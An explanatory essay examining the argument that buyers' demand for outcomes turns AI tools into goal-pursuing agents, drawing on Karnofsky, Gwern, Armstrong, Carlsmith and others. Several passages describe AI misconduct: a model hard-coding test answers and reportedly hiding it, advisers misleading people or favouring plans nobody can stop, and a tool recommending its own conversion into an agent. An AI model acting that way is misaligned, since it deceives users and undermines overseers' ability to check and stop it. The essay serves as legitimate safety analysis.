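# The argument that buyers of AI want outcomes, and that this turns tools into agents

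## What the argument claims and the terms it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) program can report what it works out and leave a person to decide what to do, or it can act on its own. Since the early 2010s, people concerned with the safety of very capable AI have debated whether developers could confine it to reporting. One common reason for doubt is that people who pay for AI usually want something to happen in the world, such as a profit, a cure or a won case. A system that produces the result should therefore outsell one that only explains how to get it, and competition should push developers toward systems that act on their own. Some proponents also expect those systems to end up with goals of their own.

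### A debt to recover

Suppose a borrower has missed a payment. One product reads the borrower's file and drafts a plan for the lender to phone first, offer a short extension, and send a formal notice if that fails. An employee then follows, changes or ignores the plan. A second product phones the borrower, listens to the explanation, proposes terms and records the agreement. The lender wants both products to help recover the money.

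Systems close to each already exist. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) describes software that the state's tax department began using in December 2009. For each tax debtor, the software compares eleven options, including a letter, a telephone call, a levy and doing nothing. It uses about 200 features of the debtor's history to look for the allocation of actions with the best long-term return, given the staff hours available and about 300 legal and business rules. The long term matters because some necessary steps bring in no money by themselves. For example, the state must file a warrant before it may levy a bank account.

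The calling version has been used in China since 2018. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a consumer lender whose AI calls late borrowers in a synthetic voice, states the overdue amount and usually asks for repayment within two hours. According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), AI is now also starting to negotiate payment arrangements under lenders' rules, while staff review cases where the borrower still cannot manage the terms. On the customer's side, PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes an AI service that calls businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers.

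### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction between tool and agent in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Both kinds of program first calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given data D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool summarises the result for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well.

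Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could run as a tool or as an agent. On the show it gave its answers itself, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky thinks nearly all modern software allows this choice, because programmers can separate the calculation from what is done with the result.

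Each week, Miller and colleagues report, the New York software handles more than 30,000 collection actions automatically and passes more than 8,000 pieces of work to staff. The randomised trial registered as *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, with 7,839 borrowers, separates deciding from acting. The same team makes the calls in both groups, but the groups differ in who decides on those calls.

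A Tool AI produces information for a person, who decides what to do with it. An Agent AI carries out actions itself, without a person approving each one. The difference in code can be very small. In emails from the year before the critique, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a sketch of a tool that fits in a few lines. It goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome, scores that outcome against what the user asked for, and reports the action with the best score. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, asked whether it wouldn't be trivial to add a main loop that used the same predictor to pursue a goal directly. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". As an example, Tallinn described a short master program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

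That last line changes who can reject a plan. The post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which comes up with two plans, to cure all diseases or to kill everybody. A tool lists both plans and a person rejects one, whereas an agent carries out whichever scored higher.

Karnofsky thought the line could move from where the programmers first drew it. Some critics objected that a powerful tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of acting. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and explain what further data would help. People could then stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. This is a sensible way to run a program, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

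### What an objective is about

What counts as success for a system is a separate question from whether it acts. An objective is output-directed if the quality of the output alone can satisfy it, whatever happens afterward, as with "write an accurate and lawful demand letter." It is world-directed if only a certain state of the world can satisfy it, as with "get the debt paid." To tell which kind an objective is, we can hold fixed the system's answer and everything it received before answering, and vary what happens next, such as whether the borrower pays or moves abroad. If the score changes, the objective is world-directed.

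The notation in *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, lets us define output-directed and world-directed objectives exactly. At each step t, the world is in a state z_t that the system cannot see directly. The system receives an observation x_t and takes an action a_t. A complete trajectory τ lists all the states, observations and actions, and a utility function u(τ) assigns it a value. Let h_t be the system's observations and actions up to and including x_t. An output-directed objective scores each action by a function q(h_t, a_t), whose inputs include neither the hidden states nor anything after step t. A world-directed objective uses a u(τ) that varies with the hidden states, for instance with whether the money has reached the lender's account by the final step.

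A strictly output-directed objective has to judge each output by itself. Suppose a developer instead trains a caller to maximise the sum of the scores q over a whole conversation. The caller now gains by steering the borrower toward replies that are easy to answer well, so its score depends on how it affects the world, through the later observations. Scoring for accuracy can cause a similar problem. Tallinn suggested in the emails that a question-answering system might have an implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true. A forecast that the borrower will pay on Friday can come true because it was a good forecast or because the forecaster got the borrower to pay. To keep the objective output-directed, the developer has to score the forecast by its fit with the evidence at the time rather than by what happens on Friday.

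Other writers have made nearly the same distinction. Karnofsky contrasted an AI "designed to bring about an outcome" with one "simply designed to report". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguished systems that "transform inputs in some known way without reference to the world" from systems that try to bring something about. Both contrasts tend to merge the objective with the act, pairing reporting with the modest objective and acting with the ambitious one, although a system with either objective could report or act.

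| | Output-directed objective | World-directed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Displays a result to a person | A recovery plan that succeeds if it is accurate and lawful | A recovery plan that hides its drawbacks so that the employee will do whatever brings in most money |
| Acts without approval of each step | A caller that gives the approved answer to each kind of reply | A negotiator that tries whatever gets the debt paid |

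The Chinese lender's calling software fits best in the lower left of the table. It sorts what the borrower says into seven broad categories and answers from scripts. It gives borrowers who ask for more time until the end of the day at most, and may suggest that those short of cash borrow from family or friends. The scripts do not change as the debt gets older, and the five upgrades that Choi and colleagues observed mainly improved how well the software recognised and understood speech. The lender wants its money, and the designers made the software press borrowers for a promise to pay. But the software can do its part by matching each reply with the right response. It speaks to borrowers by telephone, and no employee approves what it says.

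New York's software is harder to classify. Its engineers defined the reward as dollars collected, which is a fact about the world. But when the software passes a case to staff, it uses that reward only in a calculation, and Miller and colleagues don't describe it trying to make the staff comply. When the action goes out automatically, the software is pursuing the money, but only by choosing from a short list of actions within set rules, so a world-directed objective can be quite narrow.

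Published definitions of "agent" often combine taking actions with pursuing objectives. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) requires only a software system that takes actions within an environment, such as clicking a button on a user's behalf. The definition in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) covers systems that achieve goals for a user by working out a sequence of actions themselves and changing the state of other systems. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) also requires lasting effects on the environment, multi-step pursuit of objectives, and an awareness of state that persists between interactions. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a program that follows the instruction "send this email" is still a tool, while an agentic system pursues an outcome such as higher customer satisfaction.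 Sending an email changes something outside the program, so this distinction depends on how open-ended the request is, whereas Karnofsky's depends on who carries out the action.

Defining an agent as a system with goals assumes the last step of the commercial argument, because any evidence that buyers prefer agents would then show, by definition, that they prefer systems with goals. If acting and having goals are defined separately, the argument needs evidence that systems that act will also have goals.

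### The four links

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Buyers value AI for the outcomes it helps them obtain.
2. A system that acts is therefore worth more to them than one that only informs.
3. Sellers therefore build systems that act.
4. Such systems come to have world-directed objectives.

The argument starts from derived demand, which is demand for a thing because of what it helps the buyer obtain, rather than for its own sake. A lender, for example, pays for demand letters, calls and software as long as they raise repayments. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, generalises this idea when it calls autonomous systems "what we and the free market want". The idea is hard to dispute for lenders but less obvious for someone who reads a history book or looks up a word, so products that people buy for information alone are the natural place to test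 it.

Derived demand does not by itself favour systems that act. A baker's demand for flour derives from the demand for bread, and the baker still buys flour. A system that acts saves the employee from having to read the plan, choose and make the call, but it also removes the employee's chance to catch a mistake. Even if the software calls as well as the employee does, it is worth more only where the labour and delay it saves outweigh the errors a person would have stopped. That balance will differ between a reminder about a small overdue instalment and the seizure of a bank account. The "therefore" in this link depends on this comparison. Trials of advice against action on the same task would bear on it directly, as would measurements of how much time human approval adds.

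Greater value to the buyer does not guarantee supply. Sellers must be able to charge for the difference, customers must be willing to hand the task over, and the law must allow it. In 2011, Tallinn argued to Karnofsky that competition would put rival groups running powerful tools under pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed but thought the pressure mattered little, because he expected the first reckless group to win before several could compete. In the 2012 critique he took up a related objection, that people would choose agents to gain power quickly. He answered that even then, the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not deny the pressure in either reply. How strong it is now should show in what sellers charge for, what customers delegate, and where regulators or courts insist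 on a responsible person.

Most of the safety concern comes from the move from acting to world-directed objectives, because a system that succeeds only when the money arrives has a reason to mislead the people who might stop it, which a route planner lacks. Grace gives the economic case for this move. A buyer can give a goal-directed system an objective, and the system will achieve it. A system without that property may do nearly the same thinking, but somebody has to work out what the objective requires and ask for each piece. Buyers who pay to avoid that work are paying for goal-directedness, which in the loosest sense means a tendency to bring about a particular result across varied circumstances.

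How far the tendency has to go is a separate question, because a seller can deliver many outcomes with scripts. The relevant evidence is what developers reward in training and what a system does when its usual method fails. If a borrower shouted or complained about being called, a caller whose objective was to get the money would try something else. The Chinese lender's software cannot fit such a reply into any of its categories, so it speaks its closing lines and ends the call.

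## The main statements of the argument

In a passage of his 2012 critique that appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky put a technical question to people who doubted tool AI. He asked which routes to a general AI would let programmers design its goals by hand, yet stop them from replacing its instructions to execute with instructions to communicate. Several people who replied did not answer that question. They accepted that developers could build tools, but argued that customers, traders and armies would want agents instead.

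### Replies to Karnofsky in 2012

One reader compared Google Maps with a taxi. A traveller can use the map to find the way to the airport, or get into a taxi and say "Take me to the airport." The reader concluded that people will probably develop an AI with an agent mode because it would be useful. This conclusion is hard to dispute but modest. Maps and taxis both have plenty of customers, and someone who takes a taxi to the airport may still drive to work. To show that taxis will replace maps, the reader would need another premise about price or quality.

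Other readers wanted a stronger conclusion and used finance to support it. One wrote that a trading program that only advised people would lose to the fully automated traders already working in milliseconds. Someone objected that human traders still made money and would make more with a clever adviser. The reply was that programs trading alone already accounted for more than half of share trading, while people with tools still dominated where decisions took much longer, though that part of the market was probably shrinking.

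In the most ambitious of these replies, the writer asked what fraction of human occupations are "tool" jobs and what fraction are "agent" jobs, and expected agents to take over a broad range of them. In software development, for example, a tool might turn a vague design into a complete program, but somebody would still have to test it, and a company might as well automate the testing too. The writer added that Karnofsky needed tools to dominate by a wide margin, because agents with only 5 percent of the market could still account for most of the danger. If that is right, a safety argument only has to show that some buyers prefer agents, though a forecast that tools will disappear has to show much more.

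The institute's own answer rested mainly on grounds other than what buyers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, wrote *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He argued that a safe adviser would take much the same expertise to build as a safe agent, that advisers have hidden dangers, that the idea was not so obvious that overlooking it was negligent, and that the world needs full-time specialists in such questions. The most technical part, on the dangers of advice, gives the example of an adviser reporting that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, when people might be unable to check even that the protein folds as predicted. If programmers scored the adviser only by how good the end result was, it would be, in this report's terms, a Tool AI with a world-directed objective, and it could score highest by telling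 people something false that led them to act as it preferred.

Yudkowsky discusses the benefits and drawbacks of human input only in passing. Karnofsky had told Tallinn that AI would naturally develop to give advice, because most software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied with counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without asking permission, and factory robots move parts themselves instead of flashing lights on a worker's bracelet. He thought people overestimate how much software gives advice because that is the software they see. He saw consulting a person as a trade-off, and thought human input was more often than not too burdensome or added too little. The exceptions at the time, such as chess programs that took human suggestions, were mostly in areas where machines could not yet do part of the work.

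This argument supports the claim that acting is often worth more than advising, but Yudkowsky concludes from it only that Karnofsky had overestimated how readily other people would think of his solution. The examples also provide little evidence about goals. A fuel controller acts thousands of times without approval, but only within a range that its designers fixed.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, made a bolder claim in the same debate. He wrote that even if a safe tool were possible, somebody would soon build an agent, because there would always be an incentive to create an AI that could act without people in the loop. Such an AI would be far more effective at achieving its builders' goals, and far more dangerous. One such builder is enough for his claim to hold, so it hardly depends on what the average customer prefers. Karnofsky's proposed security measures are aimed at this case.

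Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described the incentive in more detail in a 2015 survey. They expected autonomous systems to take over wherever the stakes are high, opponents are also making decisions, and decisions must be fast. Their examples included trading and the American military's plan to move operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where they order each attack, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. They also cited the argument that a person close to death, or on the losing side of a war, might free an AI they knew to be dangerous, since a small chance of rescue is better than almost certain death. These cases involve rivalry or desperation, so they are weaker evidence about a buyer who has no rival and has time to read a report.

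### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on what buyers want. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), which grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, he supposes that a person asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, using only the resources the person controls, such as money, energy and social influence. The best plan uses those resources most effectively, and one of them is the AI itself, which may be more capable than all the rest. So for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

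The plan need not make this explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that has this side effect, or one that copies the AI's software into an agent. It could also lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. Armstrong's earlier *Tools versus agents* describes a related effect. A plan that people would abandon halfway doesn't achieve the goal, so a tool searching for plans that work will favour plans that nobody can stop, or that nobody would want to stop until it was too late.

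One reader of *Tools want to become agents* objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not turn itself into an agent with a lasting goal of making paperclips, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. Another reader expected future tools to be developed from earlier ones that had not turned themselves into agents, and asked why the later ones would be different. Armstrong was sure he could construct a toy case in which the tool's top plan was to become an agent, but he said the real question was how far that case applies to real systems.

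A tool can rank a plan first without wanting people to adopt it. Armstrong says that the tool is "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, but a tool with an objective that covers only its output could list that plan first, with an honest account of the risks, and its user could choose the next one. Hiding what the plan involves would raise the tool's score only if the score depended on what happens afterward. Armstrong partly concedes this when he says that whether the tool would mislead people depends on how they have programmed its preferences. His argument does show that a good adviser may itself recommend an agent, and a manager who wants results might well agree.

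### What "we and the free market want"

Later writers mostly quote Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which they date to 2016 or 2018. Gwern has kept revising it, adding remarks on later systems such as the language model GPT-3. The essay gives two separate reasons to expect agents to win over tools, one about what people will pay for and the other about how machines learn.

Gwern's economic reason is that customers in a free market want autonomous agents, and he dismisses everything else as "a surrogate or irrelevant loss function". A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Developers improve their systems on measures like this, while customers want the outcomes that the systems are supposed to lead to. Gwern gives four examples. People want to find a particular personal photo again, and nobody wants a low error score on ImageNet, a standard collection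 of labelled pictures, for its own sake. Investors want "a money pump" rather than excellent advice on a stock to hold for a few microseconds. A government wants a drone to have killed Osama bin Laden on sight rather than to report where he was an hour ago. Travellers want to arrive without driving rather than get good directions from Google Maps.

The photo search differs from the other examples because its user only wants to see a picture, and a Tool AI can do that whole job by finding and displaying it. In that example, Gwern rejects a laboratory score that no customer asked for. In the trading and drone examples, the information goes out of date before a person can use it. Directions to the airport stay good for the whole trip, but the traveller would rather not do the work of following them. The examples therefore give buyers two reasons to pay for action, speed and saved labour. The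 value of each varies from job to job, and a drone that kills on sight also leaves no chance to check who the target is before it fires.

Gwern collects cases in which people already get in the way. Human reviewers add delay, and they also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more of the games, and the human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings. As the American drone programme grew, the Air Force found it very hard to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was turning their oversight into a formality.

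Another case shows how broadly the essay uses the word "agent". Gwern says that YouTube replaced a tool with an agent when it moved from predicting the next video to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get more reward. The viewer still saw suggestions and picked one, but the system's objective now depended on what viewers did after seeing them. Under the definitions used here, YouTube's system could have a world-directed objective and still be a Tool AI.

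Gwern qualifies the conclusion in two ways. Buyers will systematically prefer agents "unless they’re considerably worse", so an agent with somewhat worse judgment can still win if it is cheaper or faster. And several things "may slow or stop" adoption, including unusual situations, legal regulation, fear of rare but very bad outcomes, and worry about failures that strike many systems at once, as when somebody hacks a whole fleet of drones. Gwern adds that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there. The economic argument therefore predicts a permanent pressure, whose effect in a given industry depends on the obstacles there.

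The argument about learning would hold even if customers wanted only answers. Gwern argues that a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat gains little from another dog, and will improve faster if it can request cats. The essay cites a known result for a toy problem, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε if the examples are random and to log(1/ε) if the learner picks them. One such problem is finding the point on a line where the labels switch from "no" to "yes". A learner that keeps requesting the label at the middle of the remaining interval halves that interval each time, so it can get within one thousandth of the line's length in about ten requests. With random examples it would need roughly a thousand.

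Gwern makes the same point with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It began by predicting the moves in records of human games, and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in the records. Gwern extends the idea to systems that choose which part of an image to examine, how long to compute and how to design their successors. He grants that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

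This second argument is easier to accept, but it gives less support to the commercial claim. Gwern counts all these choices as actions and denies any sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, but a customer can easily draw one. A medical program might choose its own training images, decide how long to study each scan, and then display a diagnosis to a doctor who decides on the treatment. The program would have all the benefits Gwern describes and still be a Tool AI. The essay's reading list includes an opposing forecast, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by Eric Drexler, which Gwern summarises as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

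### From useful agents to systems with goals

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shifted the focus from acting to planning. He was assessing the danger of AI systems that seek power, and asked whether anyone would have strong incentives to build systems that might do so. Such a system would have three properties. It would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. It would use a model of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. And that model would be accurate enough for it to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

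Carlsmith expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. Many things people care about, such as selling a profitable product, running a successful experiment or winning a political contest, involve predicting what different actions would lead to and choosing accordingly. An AI that can't do this will be of limited use for these tasks. He cites Gwern's passage on the free market in support, but his own claim is that people will want goal-directed planning, whether or not a person approves the final action. A system that can only answer questions may still be a planner in his sense if it plans how to produce its answers, but a system that writes a business plan on request, without using the plan to pursue an objective, is not.

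Carlsmith adds two other ways that AI systems could come to plan. Developers may find that training a general planner is the cheapest way to automate many tasks, even tasks that don't need one. They may also produce planning unintentionally when they train a system hard for something else, such as predicting text. Carlsmith counts both as "incentives" and explains why with an example about tables. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make them uses flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

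Carlsmith is also more doubtful than most people who make this argument. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need strategic planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and developers may choose other designs because of the danger. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. People might have expected automated driving to require a broad understanding of the situation, for example, but the self-driving cars of the time had little. A company could also get strategic planning from several modest systems working together. He says he would take substantial comfort if planners with a broad view of the world turned out not to be uniquely useful.

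In their 2022 reply to Grace, the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein used a shorter premise, that people will build goal-directed systems because they want to use them to achieve their own goals. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, whatever goes on inside it. A debt-collection script that worked on most borrowers would qualify. They think there is clearly economic pressure toward this property. That nearly follows from their definition, because the buyer in the argument is already paying for reliable outcomes.

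Unusually, Jenner and Treutlein also apply their argument to systems that only suggest plans for a person to carry out. They treat the person and the system together as goal-directed. This makes the premise easier to defend, since the pair does pursue a goal, but the premise no longer shows that the goal belongs to the machine. To argue that the pair is dangerous, they rely on the difficulty of what people will ask for.

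A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply thought the word "reliably" counted against them. The reader argued that a person who uses an AI to achieve a goal has to be able to control it, so commercial pressure favours power that the buyer can direct. The reader gave the example of modern cars, which are far more powerful than early ones but also safer, because safety technology improved faster than engines. Jenner and Treutlein had already agreed that people mostly won't build systems they know will turn out badly. They worried that buyers might not notice the harm, or that methods of control might work well up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

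### The 2025 restatements

By 2025 companies were selling products they called agents, and the argument partly described what was already happening. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense, users want it and investors are excited about it. They cite a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. They also cite similar announcements from Microsoft, xAI and Google, and measurements by the research organisation METR showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete was growing exponentially. Longer tasks, they argue, call for more initiative.

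These announcements are good evidence of what sellers were building but weaker evidence that users wanted it, because a company may promote a product to try to create demand.

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute agents' having drives of their own to training, not to customer demand. They write that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. One of their examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly, without solving the general problem, and according to users sometimes hid that it had done so. Neither Anthropic's engineers nor the users, who wanted working programs, had asked for this. Customer demand explains why companies wanted a model that could program well, but on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, this one cheated because its training had rewarded cheating that went undetected.

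Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie make the boldest version of the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. They repeat Gwern's photo and money-pump examples and then write that tools "naturally evolve toward agency". They argue that complex tasks fundamentally require a system that can adapt its plans under uncertainty, and they attribute the change to "inexorable economic incentives rather than deliberate choice". Their section on agency leaves out both of Gwern's qualifications, that the agents must not be considerably worse and that law or fear of disaster might stop their adoption, and gives no new evidence that would justify dropping them. They define an agent as a system that pursues outcomes, so their definition already includes a goal.

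### Which links each writer defends

The table compares these statements with the four links of the argument. "Assumes" means the writer relies on the link without arguing for it.

| Writer | Buyers want outcomes | Acting is worth more than informing | Sellers build systems that act | Those systems have world-directed objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2012 | Assumes | Defends briefly, from existing machines | Defends briefly, from existing machines | Argues from design, not demand |
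| Sotala | Assumes | Defends, from speed and rivalry | Defends; one builder is enough | Assumes |
| Armstrong | Does not need it | Defends, for very capable AI | Does not need it | Assumes; the user supplies the goal |
| Gwern | Illustrates with examples | Defends at length | Defends, with exceptions | Includes in the idea of an agent |
| Carlsmith | Assumes | Defends for planning, not for acting as such | Defends, with doubts | Defends |
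| Jenner and Treutlein | States as a premise | Does not need it | Asserts | Defends in a weak sense |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Asserts | Assumes | Defends, from company announcements | Defends, from training |
| Grey and Segerie | Repeats Gwern's examples | Asserts | Asserts as inevitable | Includes in the definition |

As the last column shows, only Carlsmith argues at any length that demand itself leads to world-directed objectives. Gwern, Grey and Segerie include having goals in the definition of "agent". Jenner and Treutlein require so little goal-directedness that a script could qualify, and Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to training rather than demand. Someone could accept all of Gwern's claims about traders and travellers and still expect the market to fill with systems that act within narrow rules.

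None of the works in the table tests the claim that buyers want outcomes. Their examples involve traders, armies, passengers and companies, all of whom clearly want more than information. None of the works looks for a customer who wants only an answer, although the person searching for an old photo comes close.

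## Products that people buy for information alone

Customers who want only an answer or something to read are easy to find. People pay for novels, maps, audits and second medical opinions, and in each case the seller provides information and does nothing more. These purchases count against the commercial argument in different ways, and some count against it only slightly.

One way to tell whether buyers want the information itself or only an outcome is to imagine a rival seller who offers the outcome at the same price without the information. A lender with an overdue loan would accept, because it wants repayment rather than a recovery plan to read. The offer would make no sense to someone buying a novel, because without the book there is nothing to buy. A patient who wants a second opinion about an operation might refuse, because she wants to choose her own treatment. A company that needs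 an audit could not accept. Investors believe an auditor's report because the auditor gains nothing from a favourable one, whereas a seller who promised to bring in the investment would gain from it.

So some buyers want the output itself, some want to keep the decision, and some need a seller with no stake in the outcome.

### Stories, pictures and explanations

Someone who asks an AI for a bedtime story, or for an explanation of black holes out of curiosity, has what they wanted as soon as it arrives. A defender of the argument could reply that enjoyment and understanding are outcomes too, since a reader's mind is part of the world. On that view these buyers do want outcomes, but this doesn't turn tools into agents, because a system that only displays the story already produces the enjoyment, and the power to act adds nothing. Understanding is an even harder case for the argument, because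 no other person or machine can understand a proof for a student.

Whether buyers want anything beyond the product depends more on why they buy it than on what it is. A parent who orders a picture of a dragon for a child's wall wants the picture, but an advertising agency that orders the same picture wants sales. The agency would probably pay more for a system that also placed the advertisement, tracked who clicked on it and tried a different picture the next day. Similarly, a student who only wants the marks would rather have the homework done and handed in than read an explanation of it. Counting the AI sessions that end in an explanation is therefore not enough to show how many users wanted only an explanation.

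The seller may also have goals beyond the reader's. A company that earns its money from advertising needs readers to come back, and it can train its system on whether they do. After the objective of YouTube's recommender came to depend on what viewers did next, the recommender still only made suggestions. Demand for stories gives a seller little reason to build an Agent AI, but the seller can still give a Tool AI a world-directed objective.

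### Translation and protein classification

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond do not seem to need a system that plans in pursuit of objectives, "at least at current levels of performance". He allows that the same might turn out to be true of most or all tasks in an automated economy.

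His examples describe how a system does its job but don't explain why anyone pays for it. A hotel that translates its menu wants foreign guests to order dinner. A biologist who uses a protein's sequence to assign it to a family usually wants to know what the protein does, and may ultimately hope to develop a drug. Demand for both services mostly derives from demand for something else. Still, the system's job ends when it hands a person a finished translation or classification, which people can judge without waiting to see whether the dinner sells or the drug works. The system can therefore bring buyers closer to the outcome they want without having that outcome as its objective.

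*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* sets out the case for tools before arguing against it. In one of its examples, a program learns from chemical structures labeled by whether they proved useful as drugs, then predicts which new structures will be useful, and doctors run the trials. A drug company would surely pay more for a system that delivered an approved drug, but that system would also need laboratories, patients and permission. The company can instead buy the prediction from one seller and the trial from another.

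Carlsmith qualifies the examples in a footnote, where he leaves open what methods would emerge if developers optimised systems for these tasks as far as possible. Planning might then appear unintentionally, as he thinks it could in a system that predicts text, and the designers might be unable to detect it. Translation programs already make some simple choices. Gwern notes that they improved a great deal once they could choose which parts of a sentence to focus on, but the hotel still decides what to print.

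Carlsmith's point that a general system may be the cheapest way to automate many narrow tasks has become more important since he wrote. People still buy translations for the text alone, but the translator is now often a large language model rather than a narrow system, and companies use the same models as agents that write software and run errands.

### Second opinions and strategic advice

A patient whose surgeon has recommended an operation may pay another doctor to look at the scans. She wants the second opinion because she wants to get well, which is consistent with the first link of the argument, but she doesn't want the second doctor to go ahead and operate.

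One possible reason is that she knows things the doctor doesn't, such as that she has to look after her mother until June. A better adviser could ask about these. Another is that she may not know how she weighs a longer life against more pain until she sees the options side by side. Her objective would then be incomplete, and an agent that started work at once would have to guess the rest. Careful questioning could help here too, and after enough of it a system might predict her choice quite accurately. She might then let it choose if she cares only about getting the decision right, but not if she cares about making it herself. People differ on this, and the same person may feel differently about chemotherapy than about a change of blood-pressure tablets.

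Businesses buy strategic advice for similar reasons, and Carlsmith's toy example of an automated chief executive shows how little has to change before advice becomes action. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. A second produces plans that the first rates highly, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical. A fourth breaks a plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems. Together these systems pursue higher earnings, although no single one of them has that goal.

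A board that bought only the first three parts would have a strategic adviser and would still choose the plan itself. Carlsmith points out that people can take over some of the parts, including oversight, as a check on the rest, but that a person's part makes no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does. For example, a board that approves whichever plan ranks highest isn't really making the decision.

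These cases are consistent with the first link, since the patient and the board both want outcomes. But they count against the "therefore" in the second link, because a buyer can want an outcome very much and still get less from a system that acts than from one that only informs.

### Maps and driverless taxis

Google Maps was Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, and it now competes with a system that acts. In some American cities, a traveller can either get directions or summon a driverless car. The two products share some technology. As Carlsmith understood self-driving cars in 2021, they combined map-like planning of the whole route with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do. He counted them as planners, but thought their models of the world were too limited for them to reason about power or about people switching them off. A driverless taxi is therefore an Agent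 AI with a narrow world-directed objective, which is to get the passenger to the address.

Robotaxi ridership has grown fast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total. But the company's public weekly figure has hardly changed since the spring. On November 17, 2026, a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million trips each week," according to FutureSearch.

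California's regulator publishes more exact numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier. July and August were weak, so third-quarter rides were 3 percent below the second quarter's. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with a pause in Waymo's freeway service. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*.

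The New Daily's *‘Less scrolling, more strolling’* (2026) reports that more than two billion people worldwide used Google Maps as of March 2026. This single total doesn't show growth or decline, and it is too large to reveal an effect of driverless taxis. If each of Waymo's half-million weekly rides went to a different person, and all of them gave up Google Maps, it would lose about one user in 4,000. A proper test would compare navigation app use in Los Angeles before and after Waymo arrived with use in similar cities that have no driverless taxis. Without that comparison, we can say that the taxis grew while Google Maps kept an enormous audience, but not that both grew in the same places.

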